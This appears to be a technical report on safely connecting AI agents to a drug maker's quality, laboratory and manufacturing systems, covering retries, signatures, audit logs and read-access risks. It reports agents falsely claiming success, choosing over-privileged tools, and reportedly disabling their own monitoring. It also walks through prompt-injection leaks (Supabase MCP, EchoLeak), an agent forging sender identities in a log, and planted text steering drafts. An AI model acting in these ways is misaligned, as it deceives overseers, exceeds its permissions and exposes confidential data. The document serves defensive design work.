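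A result could still reach the LIMS in the short time between the last check and the commit, and it would be missed. Many systems can update a record only if it is still at a given version, checking and writing in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The eQMS could do this for INV-0316, but it can't lock the LIMS sample at the same time. Lyu and colleagues say that closing such a gap takes a transaction or reservation that covers both systems, which few plants are likely to have between their LIMS and eQMS. A simpler measure is to read the LIMS again just after the commit and alert the investigator if anything has changed.

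### Timeouts and duplicate records

Suppose an authorised person later approves a corrective action for the tablet press. The middleware sends the eQMS a request to create the CAPA, but the connection times out. The eQMS may have created the CAPA or may never have received the request. If the middleware retries, the site could end up with two CAPAs, each with its own owner and due date, and someone would have to close one with an explanation.

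If the eQMS supports unique request numbers, the middleware can use them to prevent retries from duplicating a request. It attaches a number to each request and uses the same number for every retry. The eQMS carries out the request only once and answers any repeat with the original result.

Having the agent look for the CAPA before retrying prevents duplicates only some of the time. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with nine models on simulated services such as billing and ticketing. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked first and created duplicates in 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the agents usually sent it again, and duplicates appeared in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates appeared in 74% of trials.

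Letting every write carry a request number cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the number off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. Agents also reported success in 90% of the trials in which they created a duplicate, so their reports can't replace checking.

These results favour having the middleware manage the number. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that GPT-5.6 Luna's handling of it depended on trivial wording. The model reused the correct number in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, irrelevant number an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the correct number every time. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the number from the hash of the approval, so all retries of one approval share the same number without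 involving the model.

Not every eQMS will accept request numbers. For updates to an existing record, the version check gives similar protection, because a repeated request to change version 7 of INV-0316 will fail once the record is at version 8. A new CAPA has no earlier version to check, so the company could store the request number in a field that the eQMS requires to be unique. A second attempt to create the same CAPA would then fail.

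If that isn't possible either, the middleware should stop after a timeout and ask a person to check. The person may need to check again later, since the first request could still arrive. Developers should also find out whether the software library that connects to the eQMS retries requests by default. In Li's trials, automatic retries reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

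### Keeping the commit credential away from the agent

These checks are useless if the agent can avoid them. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that, before agents, the person who approved a software change usually also held the credential for making it. With an agent, a person may review the change in one place while the agent's process holds the credential elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without approval.

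The paper's design gives the credential only to the component that checks approvals. The paper does not solve how to enforce this, and it notes that programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials. A drug maker can run the software that commits changes on a separate server and let the agent call only the function that submits proposals.

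The middleware's own account also needs limits. It might have permission to update the listed fields of open investigations, but not to delete records, change settings or close cases. Anyone who took control of the middleware could still update those fields without an approval. The hash would not prevent this, because the middleware itself checks it.

An eQMS with native drafts can avoid much of this risk. If the investigator signs the draft in the eQMS and the signature promotes it, the middleware's account only needs permission to create drafts. No software outside the eQMS then holds a credential that can change the official record. However, the eQMS would have to call the middleware to check the LIMS before accepting the signature, and not every product will allow that.

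### Reading the record back

After the commit, the middleware reads INV-0316 and compares each field with the signed content. This can reveal that the eQMS cut off a long description or ignored a field. It won't reveal effects outside the report, such as an email to a customer or a related task that saving the report could trigger through an eQMS rule.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system to catch such side effects. It makes the change inside a database transaction and holds the transaction open while it lists everything that changed. It then compares the list with what the application approved and commits the change only if the two match. In 27 runs, they set up the database so that an acceptable command would add an extra entry, lose a row or alter a value. A tool that checked only the command let all 27 through, while the new system stopped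 them all. When they switched off the comparison, all 27 went through again.

The system can detect side effects only in the parts of the database that its developers configured it to monitor. It also needs close control of the database, which customers of a hosted eQMS rarely have. These customers can make the comparison only after the commit. The middleware can also catch at least some side effects by searching for tasks, notifications and linked records that appeared at the same time.

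If something doesn't match, the middleware should alert a person rather than attempt a repair, which would be another unsigned change. It should also hold back any step that depends on the record, such as opening the CAPA. Zhang and colleagues tested a related case by stopping their software in 90 runs after it had saved the correct data but before it had recorded the outcome. Dependent work stayed blocked in all 90 until someone could reconcile the data with the outcome record. Blocking work is inconvenient when the data are correct, but it prevents one error from leading to another.

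### Retyping, importing or committing through middleware

After reviewing the draft, a person can retype it into the eQMS or import it as a file, so a company does not have to let middleware commit anything.

| | Person retypes | Person imports | Middleware commits after signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the record | Only the person | Only the person | Middleware, with a matching signature |
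| Transcription errors | Likely over many records | Rare | Rare |
| Main new risk | A wrong value in a signed record | An outdated, altered or wrong file | A fault or intruder in the middleware |
| Check for new evidence | The person has to remember | The person has to remember, unless the import does it | Automatic |
| Software to validate for writing | None beyond the eQMS | The import function | The middleware and its connection to the eQMS |

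When a person retypes the draft into the official record, neither the agent nor the middleware writes to it. The person uses their own login, so no other program needs write credentials. This may be enough for a site with a few investigations a month.

The drawback is that people make mistakes when they copy. Suppose a person mistypes 1 field in 200 and each report has 12 fields. The chance of at least one error in a report is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. A site with 300 investigations a year would have about 17 reports with a wrong value. These rates are invented, but even a careful typist will make some errors over hundreds of records. Some would matter, such as typing 99.1% for 94.1%, which turns a failing result into a passing one. Signing the report doesn't prevent these errors, because the person signs what they typed.

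Safin and Balta think an agent is barely worth deploying if a person has to supply it with text and carry its output to another system, because this takes so much effort for so little gain. That is too harsh for investigations, where much of the benefit comes from the search and the first draft. But moving text by hand does take effort, and in the draft of Annex 11, validated interfaces are also preferred to manual transcription for critical data.

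A company can reduce retyping errors without giving any software permission to write. After the person retypes the report, the middleware reads it through its read-only account and highlights every difference from the reviewed draft. The person then confirms which differences are deliberate. Doing this before the signature catches most typing errors while they are still easy to fix.

Importing the draft as a file avoids retyping it, but the file can become outdated or change between review and upload. A person with several versions in a downloads folder could easily pick the wrong one. The middleware can help by putting the record number, version and hash in the file, but only if the eQMS or another program checks them during the import.

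Committing through middleware is the only one of the three methods that can apply all four safeguards automatically. It also takes the most work to build and validate, and a fault in it could affect every record it writes. It best suits a company with many investigations and an eQMS whose interface supports conditional updates. If the eQMS has native drafts, the middleware can create the draft and the investigator can sign it there, which gives most of the same benefits with less risk. For other companies, retyping with an automatic comparison is a sensible place to start.

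## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

Once the signed report on the failed tablet assay is in the eQMS, the system's audit trail shows that INV-0316 went from version 7 to version 8 at 11:40, what each field contained before and after, and who signed it. If the investigator retyped the agent's draft, the trail doesn't show that an agent was involved. An inspector who wants to know why the report cites five earlier investigations and not a sixth will need a separate log of the agent's work.

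### What an audit trail leaves out

Drapeau describes the usual audit trail entry as a timestamped "User X changed field Y from A to B". This is enough when a person made the change, because an inspector can ask that person for their reasons. When an agent prepared the change, the inspector may need the change's decision provenance, including the agent's objective, the model and settings it used, and where people stepped in.

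*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed the concept for automated systems that pass data to one another, often between organisations, which makes it hard to trace a bad outcome to its source. It therefore also covers a decision's later effects.

Suppose a drug plant's laboratory discovers in June that a reference standard used in March was faulty. With decision provenance, the company can search for every draft that relied on a result from that standard. The eQMS audit trail doesn't allow this search because it doesn't link a sentence in a report to the laboratory record behind it.

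Singh and colleagues presented a concept but did not test it. They also wrote that provenance alone would not solve accountability, since someone still has to interpret the records and act on them.

### What to log at each step

| Step | What to log | What it later establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The person, the time and the exact wording | Who set the task, and what it was |
| Agent | Its identity, model version, prompt version, tools and settings | Which other drafts may share a fault found in this version |
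| Reading | Each query, its filters, and the identifier and version of every record returned | What evidence the agent had |
| Tool calls | The function, inputs and result, or the refusal and the rule behind it | Whether the agent tried to exceed its permissions |
| Draft | The full text, its hash and the evidence for each field | What the agent proposed |
| Human edits | Each change, who made it and why | What the person contributed |
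| Signature | The signer, time, meaning and hash of the signed text | What the person took responsibility for |
| Commit | The record's version before and after, and the result of reading it back | Whether the official record matches the signed text |

The log has to contain the draft itself. Running the same model again with the same inputs may produce different text, so a company can't count on recreating the draft for an inspector.

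Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing this information. With "disclosed" provenance, developers write code in each application to record what they consider important, and anything they didn't think of is lost. With "observed" provenance, the underlying platform records whatever passes through it, which misses less but can produce a huge, unwieldy log.

Middleware can record every request to a system of record, because all of them pass through it. It can't detect why an investigator changed a sentence, so the software has to prompt the investigator for a reason. It can also store any reasoning the model writes out, but the queries and results are better evidence, because that reasoning may not reflect what actually determined the output.

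Long tasks can create another gap in the audit trail, because when an agent has read more than its model can take in at once, its software may condense the earlier material into a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging which identifiers and constraints each summary kept or dropped, along with a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it. In the tablet case, the agent might read all 48 matching investigations, but a summary might leave one out before the agent compares them. A reviewer who saw only a log of reads would probably think the agent had considered all 48.

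### Who is the author of a signed draft

The person who signs the report is accountable for all of it, including sentences the agent wrote. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice GMP data integrity* (2015), a post from the UK medicines regulator, explains that data must be attributable, so it should be clear who completed a record. Nobody would be accountable for a report that named the agent as its sole author. Naming only the investigator would make legal responsibility clear, but it would hide the agent's part in writing the text.

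Programmers have faced a similar problem. In the Linux kernel project, each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify their right to submit the code. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line, and the human submitter takes full responsibility for the contribution. Under the same rules, a separate "Assisted-by" line should give the name of the tool and the model version.

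In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening the second line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Christian Brauner, who wrote the patch, argued that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. One developer suggested in reply that the line could list what the model had done, such as design or testing.

That suggestion would suit an investigation report, but the report should include the model version. If a company learns that one version tends to misread dilution records, it has to find every report written with that version.

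A GMP record can show both contributions in much the same way. The signature block names the investigator, and a separate field might read "Search and first draft by investigation agent 2.3", with a link to the stored draft and edits. The meaning given for the signature also has to be accurate. Part 11 lists responsibility and authorship as separate examples, so an investigator who changed little can sign for responsibility without claiming to have written the text. If the investigator retypes the draft, the company needs to add the agent field by hand, because the eQMS cannot otherwise detect the agent's contribution.

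### A log that recorded forgeries as genuine

All of this depends on the log naming the right actor. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested whether it did in Connexin, a system they built for teams of agents in clinical research. Each agent ran in its own container (an isolated software environment) and on its own network. Agents could communicate only through a relay, which checked every message against a list of permitted routes and logged the result. The system had passed its own suite of checks.

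The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of one agent, the worker, for example through prompt injection. They derived four requirements from clinical governance, turned them into twelve attacks and ran each attack 100 times. They then strengthened the relay and repeated the attacks. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Requirement | Attacks by the worker | Original relay | Hardened relay |
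|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: each agent keeps to its role | Connect directly to the reviewer agent or to the gateway that handles outside requests; use a forbidden route or message type; write to a non-existent agent | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attribution: every action traces to the agent that took it | Pose as the reviewer; replay an old message; send a message without credentials | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
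| Non-interference: no agent can read or alter another's work | Read the gateway's messages; mark them as handled | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Protected oversight: agents can't reach audit data or outside systems | Read the log; connect to the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The original relay faced 1,100 attempts and the hardened relay 1,200, because one attack involved leaving out credentials, which the original did not use. The original relay blocked all 500 attempts to break containment but none of the other 600.

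The log was wrong in ways an investigator would have struggled to notice. When the worker posed as the reviewer, all 100 entries named the reviewer as the sender and none named the worker. When the worker marked the gateway's messages as handled, the log showed ordinary acknowledgements but not who had made them. Reading the gateway's messages left no entry. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that such a log may be worse than no log, because it leads people to draw a wrong conclusion with confidence.

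A drug maker could have the same problem if one agent drafts investigations and another checks their citations. A compromised drafting agent could send a message in the checker's name, saying that every citation is correct. Both the investigator and the log would then have a record of a check that never took place.

#### How the researchers fixed it

The original relay accepted any sender name that appeared in a message. In the hardened version, each agent has its own secret token, and the relay rejects a message if the token doesn't belong to the named sender. To stop replays, it also rejects requests that are more than 30 seconds old or that reuse a single-use number. Only a mailbox's owner can read it or mark its messages as handled, and only someone with the operator's credential can open the log. The agents' networks have no route to the internet. The changes to the relay took about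 80 lines of code.

The hardened relay blocked all 1,200 attempts. For each refused request, it logged both the identity tied to the token and the one given in the message, so the 100 impersonation attempts could now be traced to the worker.

The relay added negligible delay. For small messages, the original relay added a median of 0.29 milliseconds over a direct connection, and the hardened one added 0.53. With 16 senders at once, hardening reduced the relay's throughput by 8%, from 706 to 651 messages a second. Agents checked for new messages only every half second, which delayed delivery far more than the hardening did.

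#### How far the result carries

The attacker was a script and no language model took part, so the experiment shows what a compromised agent could do, but not how often a real one would try. It used two agents on one host, with invented data. Repeating the scripted attack 100 times adds little, because a relay that accepts sender names without checking them will do so every time.

The figure of 1,200 needs similar care because the researchers knew the twelve attacks when they built the defences. The result shows that the fixes work against those attacks, but others might still succeed. The researchers did not test attacks on the relay or attempts to escape from a container. An intruder who could read the relay's traffic could steal the tokens.

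None of this weakens the main finding, because one example is enough to show that a system can pass its own tests, keep every agent on its permitted routes and still produce a false log.

### Design rules for the log

Middleware should take the agent's identity from its credentials and ignore any name the agent puts in a tool call. The same rule applies to the person the agent is acting for. If a request includes "on behalf of the quality director", the middleware should check who logged in and started the task.

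The middleware should log refused requests as thoroughly as successful ones. A single refusal may be a harmless mistake, but a series of attempts to open another plant's records could be the first sign of prompt injection. Middleware can log only the requests that reach it, so the company also needs network logs to detect an agent that tries to connect somewhere else.

Agents should have no access to the log. An agent that could alter it could hide its own actions. Even read access would be a problem, because the log contains details of other people's cases. Only the middleware should add entries, through an account that can't change or delete existing ones.

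Alzahrani and Alaskar also suggest asking whether anyone has tested the system with a compromised agent. A company can do this cheaply in a test environment by replacing the agent with a script that sends forged names, old messages and forbidden requests. It can then check what got through and what the log shows.

### Hash chaining

These rules protect the log from agents, but an administrator might still alter it. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a method in which software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 6's hash. A program can recompute the chain from the start and report the first mismatch or missing number.

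Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite an entry and recompute every hash after it. They could also delete the most recent entries, and the shorter chain would still be consistent. To detect this, the company has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the log's administrators can't change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, but write-once storage run by a separate department or an outside service would do. The paper also notes that common tools for tracing agents rely on the operator being cooperative. That is reasonable for debugging, but less so when a manufacturer keeps the evidence about its own conduct.

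A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries were true or that the software logged everything it should have. If Connexin's original log had been hash-chained, the 100 forged messages would have passed verification.

### CHAP as a format for the log

A company can design its own log format or adopt a published one. One published option is the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft from the company Brightbeam AI that covers people's decisions as well as agents' actions. Each message records who sent it, to whom, when, and the type of event, such as assigning a task, approving a draft or handing work to the next shift. It can also include the previous entry's hash and the sender's signature. The software that coordinates the work saves each accepted message and the change it causes in a single step, so neither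 is saved without the other.

The format helps investigators tell a revised report from a new one, because a document keeps one identifier through all its revisions while each version can also have its own. An agent can also formally decline to decide, for example because the evidence is insufficient. Many systems would record that as a timeout or not record it at all.

CHAP's evidence log includes only accepted messages. The draft suggests keeping the errors from rejected messages for debugging but doesn't require it, so a drug maker would need to log refusals separately. The draft also leaves open how to keep sensitive log contents confidential, and it lists trials in real organisations as future work. The company and its regulators still have to decide whether a log satisfies GMP.

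### A sample log for the 94.1% result

This shortened log follows the tablet investigation through the middleware. The names and version numbers are invented, and "jortiz" is the investigator.

| Entry | Time | Verified identity | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:01 | jortiz | Requests a draft investigation of the failed assay on batch T-2087 |
| 2 | 09:01 | Agent, for jortiz | Starts with agent version 2.3, model version 14 and prompt version 9 |
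| 3 | 09:02 | Agent, for jortiz | Reads sample S-5512, version 3, in the LIMS: 94.1% |
| 4 | 09:04 | Agent, for jortiz | Searches past investigations at plants A and B: 48 found, 5 selected |
| 5 | 09:08 | Agent, for jortiz | Submits a draft that sets the severity class. **Refused:** only a person may set this field |
| 6 | 09:10 | Agent, for jortiz | Submits a draft without the severity class. Accepted, hash 7c1e |
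| 7 | 10:30 | jortiz | Opens the draft |
| 8 | 11:05 | jortiz | Signs. **Commit refused:** S-5512 is now at version 4 |
| 9 | 11:06 | Middleware | Updates the retest results from "None reported" to 94.6% |
| 10 | 11:38 | jortiz | Changes the probable cause from "Possible dilution error" to "Not established". Reason: the retest also failed |
| 11 | 11:40 | jortiz | Signs the text with hash e20b, taking responsibility for it |
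| 12 | 11:40 | Middleware | Commits INV-0316 as version 8, and the read-back matches |

An inspector could use it to answer questions like these:

| Question | Answer | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the draft, and which model wrote it? | jortiz, using model version 14 | 1, 2 |
| Did the agent see the retest? | No, it read the sample before the result existed | 3, 6, 9 |
| How many earlier investigations did it leave out? | 43 of the 48 it found, and it searched only two plants | 4 |
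| Did it try to do anything it wasn't allowed to? | Yes, it tried to set the severity class | 5 |
| Whose conclusion is in the report? | The investigator's, who replaced the agent's suggested cause | 10 |
| Does the official record match the signed text? | Yes | 11, 12 |

The log can't show whether jortiz read the five earlier investigations or whether the search missed a relevant one. CHAP has the same limit, and its threat model explicitly excludes a person who approves something without reading it. The log also doesn't show who performed the retest, so the inspector has to check the LIMS audit trail for that.

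### Clocks, retention and volume

Logs from several systems can be combined reliably only if the systems' clocks agree. The analyst entered the retest at 10:50. If the LIMS clock ran 20 minutes fast, its audit trail would show the entry at 11:10, five minutes after the middleware had blocked the report because of that result. All the systems should synchronise with one time source and store the time zone. The draft revision of PIC/S Annex 11 would require any change to a system's clock to have its own audit trail entry.

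The company should keep the provenance log for at least as long as the record it explains. It can't leave this to the model's supplier, whose logs may last only weeks. PIC/S's draft would also require companies to protect audit trails from change and deletion throughout the retention period. Copies would have to be searchable and sortable, so a locked PDF would not be enough.

Long retention can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting the sensitive contents and calculating the chain from their hashes. The company can later erase the contents without breaking the chain, and the erasure becomes a new entry. This would work for an operator's name in a search result, but not for anything GMP requires the company to keep.

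Hash chaining takes little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At 200 events per investigation and 300 investigations a year, that is about 31 megabytes a year. The records and drafts take up much more. To save space, the log can store only the identifier, version and hash of each record the agent read, if the source system keeps its old versions. If the LIMS overwrites version 3 of the sample when it creates version 4, the log needs its own copy of version 3, because a hash can only be used to check a copy, not to recreate it.

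Nobody will read all these entries. PIC/S's draft says that reviewing every entry may not be effective, and encourages targeted reviews and software tools. Reviewers of an agent's log can sensibly start with refusals, mismatches between claimed and verified identities, and reports that people signed within seconds of opening them.

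## What broad read access exposes

An agent that cannot change any official record can still reveal confidential data or mislead the person who signs its draft, and controls on writing do little to stop either. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) measured leaks with AgentLeak, a benchmark that counts how often agents under attack reveal private data in their answers, shared memory or messages to one another. Undefended agents leaked something in 93.95% of 496 scenarios, and adding a layer that authorises each action before it takes effect left that figure unchanged. On a separate benchmark of unauthorised actions, the same layer cut the attack success rate from 91.65% to zero.

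An agent that only reads can cause harm in four ways. Data can leave the company through an answer, a link or an outside tool. Text in a record can steer the agent. A user can learn things through the agent that their own account doesn't let them see. A person can sign a draft without knowing that it misrepresents the evidence.

### Why combining the three systems raises the stakes

The MES holds master recipes and process settings, which a competitor would want. The LIMS holds results for products not yet on the market. The eQMS holds complaints, which may describe patients' health. It also contains a lot of text written by outsiders, including the complaints and suppliers' investigation reports.

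When a single agent reads the quality, manufacturing and laboratory systems, a malicious sentence in a complaint reaches software that can also open the master recipe. If the systems are separate, that sentence can at worst mislead whoever reads the complaint.

In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a dangerous combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads potentially malicious instructions and has some way to send data out. If the agent has no access to private data, there is little to steal. If it reads no untrusted text, it may still leak something by mistake, but no outsider directs it. If it has no way to send data out, an attacker may spoil a draft but receives nothing.

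A drug maker can't remove private data or outsiders' text from an investigation, because they are the evidence. The outbound channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove, if the company recognises every form it can take. A web search sends the search terms to another company. A link can carry data in its address, and if it points to an image, the user's browser may load the image and send the data without a click. A draft sent to a supplier for comment is also an outbound channel.

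### Two leaks that researchers demonstrated in 2025

The first case involved a database connector from Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), researchers at General Analysis put instructions into data fields that a developer's agent would later read. The agent then fetched private data and wrote it into a text field the attacker could see.

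In the scenario, the developer had asked only for the latest support tickets. Willison points out that the agent used an account that bypassed row-level security, the database's rules on which rows each user may see. The agent already had access to the private tables, so the attacker didn't need it.

Supabase recommends turning on the connector's read-only mode by default. The connector then runs queries as a database user that can only read, and disables the tools that make changes. Read-only mode would have blocked the demonstrated leak, because the data left through a write. It would not have helped if the agent could also have sent email.

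The second case, EchoLeak, required no write access. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email could make Copilot send out internal data without any action by the user. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and its removal of links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, groups it with other attacks that hide stolen data in a web address.

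The security company Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

Both cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they show that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen. EchoLeak is the closer parallel for a drug maker, because a supplier's email attached to a quality event would reach an investigation agent in much the same way.

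### From a planted sentence to a signed report

An attacker may not need an outbound channel to change a record. Suppose a supplier provided the filler in the failed tablets, and its report contains a hidden message to the agent that the filler lot is irrelevant. The agent drops the lot from its comparison and drafts a report attributing the failure to the dilution step, citing only real records. If the investigator signs it, the supplier's message has influenced an official record even though the agent had no permission to write to one.

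A planted false lot number or date can mislead the agent just as well as a planted instruction, and it looks like ordinary data. A draft can also be distorted without an attacker. In Drapeau's example, an agent picks the wrong revision of a procedure, and the finished draft still looks reasonable.

Defences against prompt injection are mostly meant to stop an agent from taking forbidden actions. They offer much less protection here, because the company asked the agent to write drafts.

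### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The agent in the Supabase demonstration was one. This can also happen without an attacker, as in the case of the investigator who could get plant C's records through a shared service account.

Limiting each request to what the user may see prevents that, but information can still leak through stored material. Suppose the agent saves a summary while helping the quality director, and the summary mentions a failure at plant C. Later, the agent uses that summary to answer the investigator. Both requests pass their permission checks, but the investigator learns something their own account would not show. The same thing happens if the director's draft goes into an eQMS folder that a contract manufacturer can open.

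Saved summaries therefore need the same access limits as the records they draw on. If a summary draws on plants A and C, only people with access to both should see it. This rule is stricter than the way people usually treat their own notes, and it will sometimes withhold a harmless sentence. Most companies will probably find it simplest to give the agent no memory that lasts beyond one case and one user.

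### Whether agents limit themselves

Broad access would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do a task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) uses ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios gives an agent five turns to complete a task and six tools that can each do it. Three tools have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task needs. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

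One study measured how often agents used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool much more often after ordinary tools had failed. It did so immediately in only 5 scenarios, in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed. In a drug plant, a LIMS timeout could similarly lead an agent to export a whole table if it had one function for reading a sample and another for exporting the table.

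This problem remains even without write tools. In 99 of the scenarios, the more powerful tools exposed more data than the task needed. DeepSeek-v3.2 overreached in 38.4% of those scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.0%.

General safety training did not reliably reduce unnecessary privilege use. After training against harmful requests, a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege use worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% of scenarios.

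Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the temporary errors, and used one prematurely in 56.6% with them.

The rerun also suggests that the original score is too lenient. The score doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even though every ordinary tool works on the second call. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

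Labelling each tool with its privilege level often only delayed the escalation. Combining labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, raising the share of tasks the largest Qwen model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement but not replace it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently, usually stopping after three errors and reporting the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks, which looks poor on a benchmark, but an investigation agent that cannot reach the LIMS should probably also stop and report the failure.

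These rates are a weak guide to current products because the models are older than the best ones of late 2026, every tool was simulated, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9% between the two studies. The effect of failures is more convincing than any single rate. There is also evidence from real use. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

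### Fixed policies on tool calls

Progent enforces least privilege outside the model. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that compares every tool call with a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the failed tablet assay, a policy might look like this:

| Function | Allowed inputs |
|---|---|
| Read a sample | S-5512 only |
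| Read a batch record | T-2087 only |
| Search past investigations | This product, plants A and B, last ten years |
| Any other function | None |

If text in the supplier's report tells the agent to fetch the master recipe, the software refuses, whatever the model has concluded.

It is hard to predict which records an investigation will need. The agent may find that batch T-2091 used the same filler and need its record too. In Progent, a language model can propose a new policy during the work. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow anything the current one doesn't. The software applies a narrower policy automatically but requires approval for a wider one. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

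The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses malicious text to try to redirect agents handling email, banking, travel and office work. Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, in the same test, Progent lowered the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack, but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack.

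Much of Progent's benefit comes from its rules about tool inputs. A cruder defence in the comparison had a model choose the tools for each task but did not check their inputs. It let through more attacks than Progent and kept agents from completing more of their legitimate tasks. A company that sets permissions for each task should therefore specify which batch the agent may read, rather than let it read any batch.

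*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Drug makers have some advantage because their investigations follow written procedures, and many of those investigations will need the same few reads. They could write and test one policy per type of investigation and have the middleware fill in the batch and sample numbers.

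Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's text output. In the example of the hidden text about the filler, every tool call would comply with the policy.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the tablet case, the steps would be:

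1. A planning model sees the investigator's request but none of the records. It writes a short program, for example to read the supplier's report, extract the lot number and search for other batches that used the lot.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's report and returns the lot number.
4. The software labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks those labels before each tool call.

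Hidden text in the report can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives that text. It can still make the second model return the wrong lot number. The labels listing who may read the data would also help with the confused deputy problem, since the software could block the investigator from seeing a summary that includes data from plant C.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent put untrusted text into its request to another, and the second agent treated that text as an instruction.

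The researchers demonstrated this failure with a malicious entry in a database of job applicants. All three agents used CaMeL, yet one emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel reduced the rate of this failure to zero. A drug maker would need the same precaution if one agent searched the eQMS and another wrote the report.

Without CaMeL, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, both newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the newer models are immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success in large-scale tests against every frontier model tested.

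On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any results. This constraint is awkward for a root-cause investigation, where the next question depends on the last finding. It is less of a problem for a fixed job such as assembling a batch's history.

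Some of the failures would be hard for a reviewer to notice. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued. In an investigation, this could put data from the wrong tablet press into the draft, even without an attacker. The middleware should therefore check that each result matches the batch, equipment and dates in the request.

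The low attack rates also need careful interpretation. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL and found that much of the protection came from runs that were safe but did not finish the task. Of these 5,581 runs, 4,706 made no more than two tool calls.

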